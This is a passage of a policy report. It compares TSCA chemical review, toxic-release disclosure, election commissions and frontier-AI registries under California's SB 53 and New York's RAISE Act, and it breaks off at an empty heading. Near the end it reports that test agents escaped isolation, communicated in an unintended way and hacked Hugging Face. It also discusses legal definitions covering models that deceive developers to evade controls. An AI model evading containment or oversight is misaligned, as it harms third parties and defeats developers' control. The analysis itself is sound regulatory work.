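In September 2026 the court threw out another of the new rules, which restricted methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, along with the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) explains that the judges found too little evidence for the agency's risk assessment. Changing the statutory test has evidently not made judgements on existing chemicals easy to defend.

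### A required finding on every new chemical

The 2016 amendments, known as the Lautenberg Act, also stopped new chemicals from entering the market by default when the EPA missed its review deadline. A new chemical now cannot go on sale until the EPA has made a finding about its risk, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chemicals in Commerce* (2026). The review period is still 90 days and can be extended by up to 90 more. If the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee and continue the review, and the chemical stays off the market.

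The EPA estimated that the change increased its workload about fivefold. By April 2025, it had completed 2,267 cases under the new law. It allowed 777 chemicals or new uses without restrictions and 1,001 with restrictions or conditions, while companies withdrew 466. It blocked only 23, at least until the company supplied more data, and a court later vacated the orders in nine of those cases. Review also has an effect beyond these refusals, because the EPA often attaches conditions and some companies withdraw when they expect a bad result.

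The law also leaves the EPA considerable discretion, as its clearance figures show. The agency cleared 267 of 402 completed cases without restrictions in the 2019 fiscal year, but only 20 of 145 in 2023. The mix of chemicals may have changed, but such a large drop probably reflects changes in policy as well. These changes do not simply follow the party in power. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (Duvall, Carra and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, under a Republican administration, as in 2019, the agency made only 13 findings that a chemical or microorganism was "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk.

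A backlog of new chemical reviews formed almost at once. The Environmental Defense Fund (2017), a campaign group, noted that it had fallen from 300 cases to below 150 in the first half of 2017. In *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*, by Rizzuto, an EPA official recalls that it had risen to 500 in 2019 and fallen to 200 by 2021. Duvall and colleagues counted 571 cases on 1 June 2026, slightly below January's 584.

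That total includes applications for exemptions, such as those for chemicals made in small quantities. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, gives a separate count of 453 new chemicals under review in late May. Of these, 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year.

Companies cause some of this waiting. In April 2025, 136 of the 427 full notices under review were with the companies, which still had to supply information or sign an order. Companies also sometimes send new data halfway through a review, which forces staff to redo an assessment. The other two-thirds or so of the notices were with the EPA, which does not have the staff to clear them quickly. Even so, its 2027 budget request would cut the equivalent of about 61 full-time jobs from its TSCA work.

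Filings have also fallen, from 589 premanufacture notices in the 2015 fiscal year to 167 in 2024. The American Chemistry Council blames uncertainty about reviews and warns that companies will develop new chemicals abroad. Filings dropped soon after the law changed, which fits that explanation, but the figures don't show how many of the missing chemicals would have been useful or harmful. Counting the backlog doesn't measure the harm from wrongly refusing useful chemicals or wrongly approving harmful ones either.

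Congress has considered amending the law again but has not yet done so. A House draft would require the head of the EPA to explain each missed deadline in writing, let the agency exempt chemicals that another developed country had already approved, and direct reviewers to weigh how likely a risk was to occur. A Senate draft concentrated on new chemicals and would have extended the EPA's power to charge fees by 20 years (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*, 2026). With elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments and extended the fee power only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Aidala wrote in November that Congress might still renew the fees before the new members arrived but was unlikely to make larger changes (*The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted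 Waters*, 2026).

None of the drafts would simply restore the old default. If an agency had too few examiners to meet its deadlines, letting developers release AI models without a decision would turn licensing back into registration, while making them wait would impose a moratorium that legislators had not voted for.

### What confidentiality claims hide

A public register is useful only if people can understand its entries. Companies filing under TSCA can claim parts of a filing as confidential business information, including the chemical's identity, its maker and the quantity produced. If the EPA accepts a claim over identity, the public inventory shows a generic name that may fit many substances. The Government Accountability Office found in 2005 that about 95 per cent of premanufacture notices contained at least one confidentiality claim.

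The law requires the EPA to publish health and safety data, but a company can make the data much less useful to people outside the agency by hiding a few words, such as a substance's name. If a published study reports liver damage in rats from an unnamed substance, a factory worker cannot tell whether she handles it, a customer cannot avoid it, and a toxicologist cannot compare the result with earlier research.

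Companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, because a rival that learned the structure of a new chemical could copy it without paying for the research. The 2016 amendments tried to limit the secrecy by making most confidentiality claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. The first claims under this rule began to expire on 22 June 2026, and the EPA now posts monthly lists of those about to lapse. This will help with old filings, but a new chemical can still spend its first decade on the market under a generic name.

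Disputes over access continue in court. Duvall and colleagues report that the Environmental Defense Fund obtained an order requiring the EPA to hand over unredacted notices, but only under a protective order. Arkema, a chemical company, then sued to stop the agency from handing over the company's notices.

When outsiders cannot read a filing, oversight depends on officials reading it, and they sometimes fall far behind. TSCA requires companies to notify the EPA when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. EPA (2025) announced in October that it had cleared an extensive backlog of these notifications. Staff had reviewed more than 3,000 that companies had submitted as required, and referred more than 900 to other parts of the agency. California's confidential reports of AI incidents will similarly be of little use unless the state's emergency office has enough people to read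 them.

### Publishing emissions without judging them

The Toxics Release Inventory is a test of how much publishing data on chemical releases can achieve without limiting them. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they released into the air, water or land, or sent elsewhere as waste. The EPA publishes the figures by plant and by chemical. Most of the recorded releases are legal. Companies rarely claim a chemical's identity as a trade secret, and they must justify the claim when they file.

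The EPA released the first figures in June 1989. James Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, examined whether journalists and investors learned anything new from them. He found that newspapers and magazines were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. He also estimated how the share prices of more than 400 publicly traded companies would normally have moved that day, given the movement of the whole market. Actual returns were lower than estimated on average, and the difference was statistically significant. It amounted to an average loss of $4.1 million in market value per company on the day of the release.

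This is a small sum for a large manufacturer, but it shows that investors learned something they thought would cost the companies money, perhaps through lawsuits, clean-up bills or stricter regulation. If so, part of the register's power came from courts and regulators that could act on the information.

In *Information as Regulation*, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) examined whether companies cut pollution after their share prices fell. They compared the later emissions, relative to revenue, of the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most on the news with those of other companies in the same industries. The 40 companies cut their reported emissions by more than their peers, including peers that had previously polluted more for each dollar of revenue.

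The comparison with peers makes it less likely that an industry-wide trend explains the result. It does not rule out other causes, because inspectors may also have paid closer attention to companies with bad publicity. In 1990 Congress tightened the Clean Air Act, and in 1991 the EPA began asking large polluters to make voluntary cuts in 17 chemicals. Konar and Cohen also had to measure progress with figures the companies supplied.

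Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half in a little over a decade, and officials often cited the decline as a success for disclosure. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared large reported drops in air emissions with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. The monitors did not always show a similar fall in the chemical's concentration.

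They also tested the numbers against Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit appears in many kinds of data that span a wide range. The expected share of numbers beginning with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30 per cent should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. People who guess or invent numbers tend to fail to reproduce this pattern. The monitor readings followed it, but the companies' reports did not always. The departures were statistically significant for lead and nitric acid, which regulators control especially strictly.

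Neither test proves fraud. A monitor may stand upwind of the factory or pick up pollution from elsewhere, and companies may legally estimate their releases, which can produce too many round numbers. Still, some of the reported improvement probably happened only on paper, although the evidence does not show that the whole decline was false. The pressure on companies to report lower emissions may have contributed to the false improvement. De Marchi and Hamilton could detect the problem because the EPA had measurements that the companies did not control. For a filing about an AI model, the nearest equivalent would be a test by an independent evaluator with its own access to the model.

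## How election commissions judge speech and spending

Election commissions have to judge politicians, who usually choose the commissions' members and set their budgets. They mostly judge conduct, such as whether a campaign accepted an illegal donation. The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), for example, enforces the rules on political money and keeps the public record of it. A few commissions also judge content, such as whether campaign advertisements are true. South Australia's electoral commissioner rules on misleading advertisements, and a commission in Ohio did the same until federal courts struck down the state's law.

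### How the FEC handles reports and complaints

More than 16,000 political committees file reports with the FEC, according to its *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*. The reports show what each committee raised and spent, and name its larger donors. The FEC publishes them, and its staff check for missing data and donations above the legal limit. In this role the FEC is a registry that does modest checking, much like the US clinical trial register.

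A case usually begins with a complaint, which anyone can file. The accused person or committee can respond, and lawyers in the general counsel's office recommend what to do. The commissioners then vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that someone broke the law. A yes vote can lead to an investigation or to settlement talks. After an investigation, the commissioners vote on whether there is "probable cause", a stricter test. If they find it, the FEC has to seek a settlement, usually with a penalty. If the talks fail, it has to sue because it cannot simply impose a fine.

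Late and missing reports are an exception. Since 2000 the FEC has been able to fine committees for these directly, using a published scale based on how late the report is and how much money it covers. In the 2024 fiscal year the commission closed 132 late-filing cases and imposed fines in 98 of them (74 per cent). Of the 134 ordinary enforcement cases it closed, 26 (19 per cent) ended in a settlement (FEC, 2026). Some of this gap reflects the quality of the cases, since staff find late reports in their own records while anyone can send in a weak complaint. Commissioners also have much less to argue about when the only issue is whether a report arrived on time.

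### Four votes on a divided commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. It needs four votes to open an investigation, approve a penalty, write a rule or go to court, so no party can do any of these alone. Congress intended this structure to guard against partisan enforcement (Garrett 2009, *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)*). When the commissioners split evenly, they have neither cleared the accused nor found a violation. Some campaign lawyers treat a deadlock as an opportunity to test the limits of the law, while others consider the question still open (Garrett 2025, *Federal Election Commission*).

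Deadlocks were once rare. Public Citizen's *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing* counts 2 split votes out of 612 on enforcement actions in 2007 and 132 out of 386 (34 per cent) in 2019. Ravel (2017), then a Democratic commissioner, reported a similar rise, from 2.9 per cent of substantive votes in cases closed in 2006 to 30 per cent in 2016. She accused a bloc of commissioners of using the four-vote rule as a veto. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Is FEC deadlock good or not?*, which partly describes a different period, replies that ties typically make up less than 5 per cent of substantive votes, but concedes that the share has occasionally reached 20 to 30 per cent.

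Later figures come from answers that the FEC gave to a congressional committee. Staff examined 451 enforcement cases that the commissioners had discussed in closed meetings since April 2019 and closed by May 2023. In 289 of them (64 per cent), at least one vote ended without four commissioners supporting the same position. In 64 cases (14 per cent), every vote except the one to close the file was split.

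In *Supplemental Responses*, three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, objected that these percentages overstate the division. Commissioners often propose a motion they expect to lose, to put their preferred outcome on record, and may then agree on something else. The count also left out 168 cases that at least four commissioners had settled in a single vote without a meeting. Including those cases lowers the shares to 46.7 and 10.3 per cent. The correction is fair, and suggests that the commission failed to agree on anything of substance in about one case in ten. The count does not show how much those cases mattered, because it treats a small bookkeeping error the same as a dispute over millions of dollars.

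Ending deadlock can loosen the rules instead of tightening enforcement. The four-vote rule prevents one party from acting alone, but from mid-2022 one Democratic commissioner, Dara Lindenbaum, often voted with the three Republicans. The Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) counts more than 30 decisions in two years in which a four-vote majority loosened the rules. In one of these, the commission let a Texas political committee plan its door-to-door canvassing with federal candidates, reasoning that leaflets handed out this way were not a "public communication". The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules, considers such decisions worse than ties because they set precedents.

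### Filing without a quorum

The FEC began 2025 with six commissioners. One resigned in January, and President Trump dismissed another, Ellen Weintraub, who disputes that he had the power to do so. On 29 April the remaining four voted unanimously to fine Maxine Waters, a Democratic member of Congress, $68,000, according to IVN's *FEC's Final Action Before Its Latest Shutdown* (2025). A third commissioner left the next day, so the commission could no longer reach four votes. Another left in October, leaving only two commissioners, both Democrats.

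The general counsel's lawyers kept working, and sent the commissioners first reports on 65 cases between October 2025 and June 2026, according to the FEC's *Status of Enforcement* (2026). Over the same nine months the agency received 119 new cases, closed none and collected no penalties. It had closed 154 in the previous fiscal year. By late July, 157 reports were waiting for a vote. Without a quorum, the commission could not authorise new lawsuits or, in some cases, its own defence when it was sued, as it told a federal court in its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). The Justice Department could still prosecute crimes, but the FEC could not penalise civil violations during a midterm campaign that forecasters expected to be the most expensive on record, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026).

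The registry, by contrast, stayed open. NOTUS reported that even during the government shutdown of late 2025, committees still had to file and the public could still read the reports. The law requires committees to file, and staff can receive a report, check it for missing data and post it without a vote by the commissioners.

This is good evidence that a registry can outlast the adjudicator it belongs to, but parts of the registry also stopped working. The commission closed no late-filing cases in the last three months of 2025, so committees that missed a deadline faced no immediate fine. It also needs four votes to change its reporting forms. Its internal rules let a smaller group approve some routine business, including notices about committees that have failed to file, but only if members of both parties agree. The FEC Office of the Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges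 Facing the FEC for FY 2026* (2025) explains that two Democrats therefore could not approve even this routine business. The same report counts 52 staff departures over 15 months, 13 of them from the office that oversees compliance, and describes filing software almost 30 years old.

Committees also had reason to expect that the FEC would regain its quorum. It can seek civil penalties for five years after a violation, and its three earlier losses of a quorum each lasted nine months or less. A registry that had permanently lost its enforcer might have more missing reports. An AI registry would also have to revise its forms more often than the FEC does, because the tests that matter for one generation of models may be out of date for the next. Its staff would therefore need the power to update forms and fine late filers without a vote by political appointees.

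The Senate took ten months to act on two Republican nominees to the FEC, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. A committee approved them along party lines at the start of December 2026 (Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December and seemed likely to confirm them (Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). They would inherit more than 300 cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit. With only four commissioners in office, every decision would have to be unanimous, so any one commissioner could block a case.

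### South Australia's rulings on misleading advertisements

South Australia has banned misleading election advertisements since 1985. Section 113 of its Electoral Act makes it an offence to publish an advertisement containing a statement "purporting to be a statement of fact" that is inaccurate and materially misleading. The Electoral Commission of South Australia explains these elements to candidates before each election, most recently in its *Candidate Briefings* (2026). Opinions, predictions and ordinary political talk are exempt, and The Point's *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn't everyone else?* (2026) stresses how little material the law covers.

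When a voter complains, the electoral commissioner can ask the advertiser to withdraw the advertisement and publish a retraction. If the advertiser refuses, the commissioner can ask the state's Supreme Court for an order. The offence also carries a fine, but a quick retraction is more useful to voters, who may vote within days. According to The Australia Institute's *Truth in political advertising* (2024), the commission needs only about five staff to handle all election complaints. The institute campaigns for a similar federal law.

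Before the 2018 state election, the commissioner ruled against claims by Steven Marshall, the Liberal opposition leader, and a federal Labor senator. Marshall had advertised that his energy policy would save households more than $300, which the commissioner found misleading because many of the savings would have occurred anyway. The senator retracted his claim, but Marshall had not retracted his when SBS published *SA parties chided for 'misleading' claims*. Marshall won the election and became premier.

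Marshall's $300 claim also shows that narrow wording still requires judgement. To rule on it, the commissioner had to consider what electricity bills would have been without the policy, a forecast on which economists could disagree.

The Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which contains Canberra, passed a similar law in 2020 and first used it in a general election in 2024. The legal scholar Ng found that its commission received very few complaints compared with South Australia's, and that all the political participants supported the law. These findings are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the law made campaigns more honest, because the parties told Ng they had not changed how they checked their advertisements. Several interviewees complained that they could not appeal the commission's decisions. A single commissioner can rule quickly and cannot deadlock, but a party that loses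 a ruling in the last week of a campaign has little time to get a mistaken ruling corrected.

### Why the Australian and British commissions refuse

The Australian Electoral Commission, which runs federal elections, says it does not judge the truth of campaign claims. Federal law bans only material that may mislead people about casting a vote. In 1981 Australia's High Court held that this covers filling in and lodging the ballot paper, but not deciding whom to support. The commission also has a practical reason not to judge claims, because the losing side has to trust its count and might not if the commission had called that side's main advertisement a lie two weeks earlier.

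South Australia's commissioner also runs elections and has ruled on advertisements for decades, so one office can do both jobs, at least in a small state. The federal commission has to make some awkward rulings too. In 2022 it decided that signs showing two independent candidates as members of the Greens broke the law because they could mislead people filling in their ballots.

Federal politicians have twice tried to go further. Parliament banned untrue election advertising in 1983 but repealed the ban the next year, after a committee concluded it was unworkable. The Labor government later promised a law before the 2025 election, according to the Susan McKinnon Foundation's *Truth in Political Advertising* (2024). The government introduced a bill based on the South Australian model in November 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election.

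The UK's Electoral Commission regulates campaign spending and checks that campaign material names whoever is behind it. It has no power to regulate the truth of political claims and has not sought it, arguing that this would draw it into the campaign debate. Britain's advertising industry watchdog stopped handling complaints about political advertisements in 1999. The main exception in British law is for false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, which the police and the courts handle. In November 2010, six months after the election, an election court removed Phil Woolas, a Labour member of Parliament, for falsely linking his opponent to violent extremists during the campaign.

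### How Ohio's false-statement law fell

Ohio made it a crime to publish a false statement about a candidate in order to influence an election, if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A first conviction could bring six months in jail and a $5,000 fine. Complaints went to the Ohio Elections Commission, which had three members from each main party and one independent. If an election was near, a panel quickly decided whether there was probable cause, and the full commission then held a hearing. If the commission found clear and convincing evidence of a violation, it had to refer the case to a prosecutor.

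In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, a group that opposes abortion, campaigned against Steve Driehaus, a Democratic congressman from Cincinnati who had voted for that year's national health insurance law. The group planned a billboard saying he had voted for "taxpayer-funded abortion". Driehaus replied that the law did not allow federal money to pay for abortions. The group thought it did, because the law subsidised insurance plans that could cover them. Both sides could quote the same statute, so they disagreed mostly about what counts as funding.

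Driehaus's lawyer threatened the billboard's owner with legal action, and the owner refused to run the advertisement. In October Driehaus also complained to the commission. A panel found probable cause by two votes to one, and he began demanding testimony and internal messages from the group. The parties agreed to postpone the full hearing until after the election. Driehaus lost his seat and withdrew the complaint, so the commission never ruled on whether the claim was false. Even so, the billboard had not gone up, and the group had spent the last weeks of the campaign defending itself.

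The group challenged the law in federal court. Two lower courts dismissed the case, reasoning that the group no longer faced a real threat of punishment. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the group intended to make similar claims again, anyone could file a complaint, and the commission handled roughly 20 to 80 false-statement complaints each year. The justices added that an opponent could time a complaint to disrupt a campaign just before a vote. They did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

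A district judge struck it down later that year, and the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld his ruling in 2016. The appeals judges accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections, but found the law far too broad for that purpose. It covered trivial falsehoods as well as important ones, and applied to businesses that only carried a message, such as the billboard's owner. The commission had no way to screen out frivolous complaints before the first hearing, and did not have to reach a final ruling before polling day.

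South Australia's law avoids some of these faults. It covers only material errors, and it gives a defence to publishers who had no part in writing an advertisement and no reason to know it was misleading. But it could still fail in the United States, where courts are much more suspicious of officials who rule on political speech. The Ohio commission's balanced membership did not save it. Even if its members had been fair, a candidate could have used the complaint process to silence an opponent.

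### Judging what a model says and what a developer does

An AI regulator would face Ohio's problem if it ruled on how a model answers political questions. A 2025 executive order already requires US agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A government can set terms for its own purchases more freely than it can punish speech, but an official would still have to decide whether a chatbot's summary of an abortion bill was neutral. The regulator's workload would be much larger than South Australia's, because a chatbot answers millions of questions and few of its answers resemble a finished advertisement.

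Some limits on what models say are less contentious. For example, a rule against giving instructions for making a dangerous pathogen is about the harm the answer could do, and a regulator can apply it without taking a side in an election.

Whether a developer kept its own commitments is a question of conduct. Larch, the imaginary developer from the first section, promised to hold back any model that answered more than half of 200 questions about pathogens until it had added safeguards. To check whether Larch kept this promise, an investigator needs the test score, the release date and a record of the safeguards. This is close to the FEC's late-filing cases, where the commissioners usually agree. If Larch had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, its case would look more like the Texas canvassing dispute, in which commissioners had the same facts but disagreed about what the rule meant.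 A developer that writes its own framework has an incentive to use vague words, so a law that enforces these frameworks also needs to require measurable commitments.

Statements about risk fall in between. If Larch reports a score of 31 per cent when its own records show 64, a regulator can use documents to prove the statement false, without settling a political argument. But if Larch calls its model "safe", the regulator first has to decide how much risk that word allows. South Australia's distinction between facts and opinions is useful for this, and California's SB 53 arguably needs a similar one, since it penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

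Even a well-defined conduct rule can be vulnerable to the tactics Driehaus used. If any rival could file a complaint a week before a release and demand the developer's internal messages, some would do so to cause delay. A body that accepts complaints about AI developers would need to screen them before notifying customers or the press, and rule by a fixed date.

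## Registries for frontier AI

A registry for frontier AI would avoid most of the disputes over rulings that election commissions face. Researchers have proposed such registries since 2023, and California and New York have passed disclosure laws that serve some of the same purposes. The European Union (EU) has passed a law requiring a public database of high-risk AI systems, and China announced a national filing system for algorithms in 2021. These schemes differ in who can read the filings and whether anyone can verify them.

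### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Hadfield and colleagues wanted each country to register generative models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers would describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. In the United States, a secure office in an existing department, such as Commerce or Energy, could run the registry at first. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

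McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned this idea into a detailed design, with Hadfield as a co-author. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of four conditions:

- The developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- The training data came to at least 10^14 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- The model uses at least 10^12 parameters, its internal numerical settings, while running.
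- The developer used at least 10^23 operations, and the model specialises in or has shown dangerous ability in a high-risk field such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication.

The computing threshold in the last condition is only a thousandth of that in the first, because small specialised models can also be dangerous. McKernon and colleagues set the thresholds just above the levels of models then on the market. The largest known training set, for Meta's Llama 3.1, had an estimated 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, about a sixth of the token threshold. They warned that officials would have to keep revising the figures, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computing power. A fixed threshold can therefore miss models that belong on the register.

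The form would cover the model's general architecture, its hardware and security, how its developer monitors it after release, and whether outsiders can download it. Developers would also report the results of any safety tests they had run, but the registry would not require particular tests, because McKernon and colleagues thought the available ones were too immature to make compulsory. This weakens the design, since a developer that had not tested whether its model could help with pathogens would have nothing to report on that risk.

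Developers also release many versions of the same model. By 2024 at least fifty models shared the name GPT-3, and a full form for each would have created too much paperwork for the registry. The proposal groups versions into families and requires a full new entry only when a version exceeds the family's previous best by a set margin, such as 20 per cent more training computation. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year.

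McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly everything confidential, partly because test results could show criminals what a model can do. The public could look up only whether a model was registered. They also suggest giving developers a logo or verifiable "stamp of approval" to display. This seems unwise, because clinics selling unproven stem-cell treatments benefited from being listed on ClinicalTrials.gov even though no official had endorsed the listing.

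### Registration without a licence

Both proposals set the deadline at public release. McKernon and colleagues considered an earlier deadline because the FDA requires drug companies to file before they test a new drug on people. They decided against it because a developer cannot reliably describe a model that is still being trained, and many experimental models never reach the public. But they acknowledged that a model could escape control or leak during testing.

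In July 2026, an unreleased model caused harm outside its developer's premises. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) describes how OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them running on an internal research model, with the usual safeguards turned off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A registry that listed models only after their public release would have had no entry for the research model.

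McKernon and colleagues also ruled out licensing and mandatory safety standards. Licensing works, they argued, in mature industries where regulators understand the risks and know which precautions reduce them. AI testing, security practice and incident reporting had not reached that stage, so a regulator would be enforcing rules without understanding their effects. Licensing would also cost the government and companies more, slow down releases and provoke opposition from developers. A registry could gather the knowledge needed to write sound standards.

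The immaturity of tests for AI models is a good reason not to write detailed technical standards too early. It is a weaker reason to let every release go ahead, since not knowing a model's risks is also a reason for caution. The registry's entries on capabilities would come from the same tests, so officials would be learning from doubtful figures.

The proposals are also closer to licensing than they first appear. Hadfield and colleagues would punish "inadequate or deceptive disclosures" with at least removal from the register, after which nobody could lawfully use the model. Officials would therefore have to judge what counts as adequate disclosure, and could take a model off the market if its filing fell short. McKernon and colleagues insist that their registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, audits and compulsory off switches among the measures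 it could later support, so developers have some reason to see it as a first step.

### What developers file in California and New York

Both states considered stricter laws before choosing disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that the governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts to suggest another approach. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the earlier text on Counsel Stack. That clause would have given a court a safety standard to apply. An amending bill in the New York State Senate's records replaced the original text with a version that has no such ban, which became law in March 2026.

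The new RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of SB 53, including its computing threshold for frontier models and its $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. It creates the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to receive the filings.

| Filing | Who files | California | New York | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration statement | Large developers | Not required | To DIGIT, renewed at least every two years | DIGIT publishes a list of filers |
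| Safety framework | Large developers | On the developer's website | On the developer's website | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers | On the developer's website by the release date | On the developer's website by the release date | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | To the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | To DIGIT, normally every three months | Officials |
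| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | To DIGIT within 72 hours | Officials |

The transparency report covers simple facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and supported languages. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical. However, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) says that a framework must describe the developer's methods "in detail", a small difference that could help an enforcer object to a vague framework.

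New York is stricter about timing. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. Both states also require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. To report on internal use less often than every three months, a developer needs DIGIT's agreement in New York, but in California it can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing.

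New York, like California, exempts incident reports from its public records law. It also exempts the reports on internal use, but that exemption cites section 1421, while the duty to send the reports is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, and a court may have to decide what the exemption covers.

In New York, as in California, only the Attorney General can seek the main penalties. Both states cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, but New York raises the cap to $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). New York's RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue. Both states' penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model and concealed an incident would break either law without risking these fines.

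### New York's office and its portal

DIGIT belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in New York. The state announced DIGIT's first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, which gave large developers less than two months to register. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the portal requires a login and the state has not named any registered company.

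DIGIT will have to publish a list of registered developers once the law takes effect, but the list will reveal little about their models. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) specifies what the registration statement must contain: the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. A privately held company must name everyone who owns a stake of 5 per cent or more, or who sold one in the past five years. The statement does not have to include a model's size, training data or test results, so DIGIT will learn about the models from other filings.

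A large developer cannot lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This requirement differs from licensing because the section contains no safety test that would let DIGIT refuse a complete statement. If a developer fails to file or submits false information, DIGIT can hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 a day. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. However, DIGIT can impose the fine itself, whereas the library that runs ClinicalTrials.gov has to wait for the FDA to act.

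Developers do not automatically have to send DIGIT their safety frameworks, but the office can change this by rule (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). DIGIT may also get help judging the frameworks. The state has set up a research centre at Binghamton University to test frontier systems independently (Daws, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*, 2026). The centre will review frameworks with DIGIT, and the state plans to involve more than 80 researchers, according to 張's *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026).

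That would be substantive review, which goes well beyond keeping a register. But the RAISE Act, like SB 53, does not require a framework to be good, so the reviewers could not order a developer to improve a weak one. They could embarrass the developer if they published their criticism, and their findings might help the Attorney General show that it had broken its own commitments.

Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026. Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will head the unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). DIGIT must consider passing incident reports and risk summaries to the Attorney General but does not have to send them.

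New York has given the register and the main job of enforcing it to separate bodies, as Congress did for clinical trials. A team created partly to enforce the RAISE Act may give it more attention than the FDA gives to overdue trial results. But the team also handles scams, privacy, cybersecurity and the state's chatbot laws. Those areas will produce complaints from identifiable victims, which a missing summary of internal risks probably will not.

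### The first year of SB 53

Under SB 53, developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites. Anthropic, for example, published a framework for complying with the law in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The law does not create a central public library of these documents, so researchers comparing developers must collect them from each site and watch for changes. A developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and give a reason for it.

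The public knows much less about the confidential filings. California's emergency office does not have to report on incidents until 1 January 2027, and will then send the governor and legislature only anonymised, aggregated information. So during the law's first year, the public has no official count of the incidents that developers have reported. New York's equivalent report will not come until 2028.

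Even a full count would leave out some serious events, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. In AGORA's text of the law, three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test designed to bring out that deception.

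The Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify under this definition. If nobody was hurt, it could count only as the fourth kind. OpenAI's agents got around their isolation, but it is arguable whether they deceived OpenAI or only found a gap in its defences. OpenAI was testing them for hacking, so the exclusion for deception tests may not apply. A developer has to settle such questions before it files, and it has some incentive to decide that an event does not count.

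Confidentiality also makes it harder for states to learn from each other's reports. Narayan proposes that New York share its reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. More officials could then notice if a company gave different accounts of the same risk, although the public still wouldn't see the reports.

### The ban on false statements

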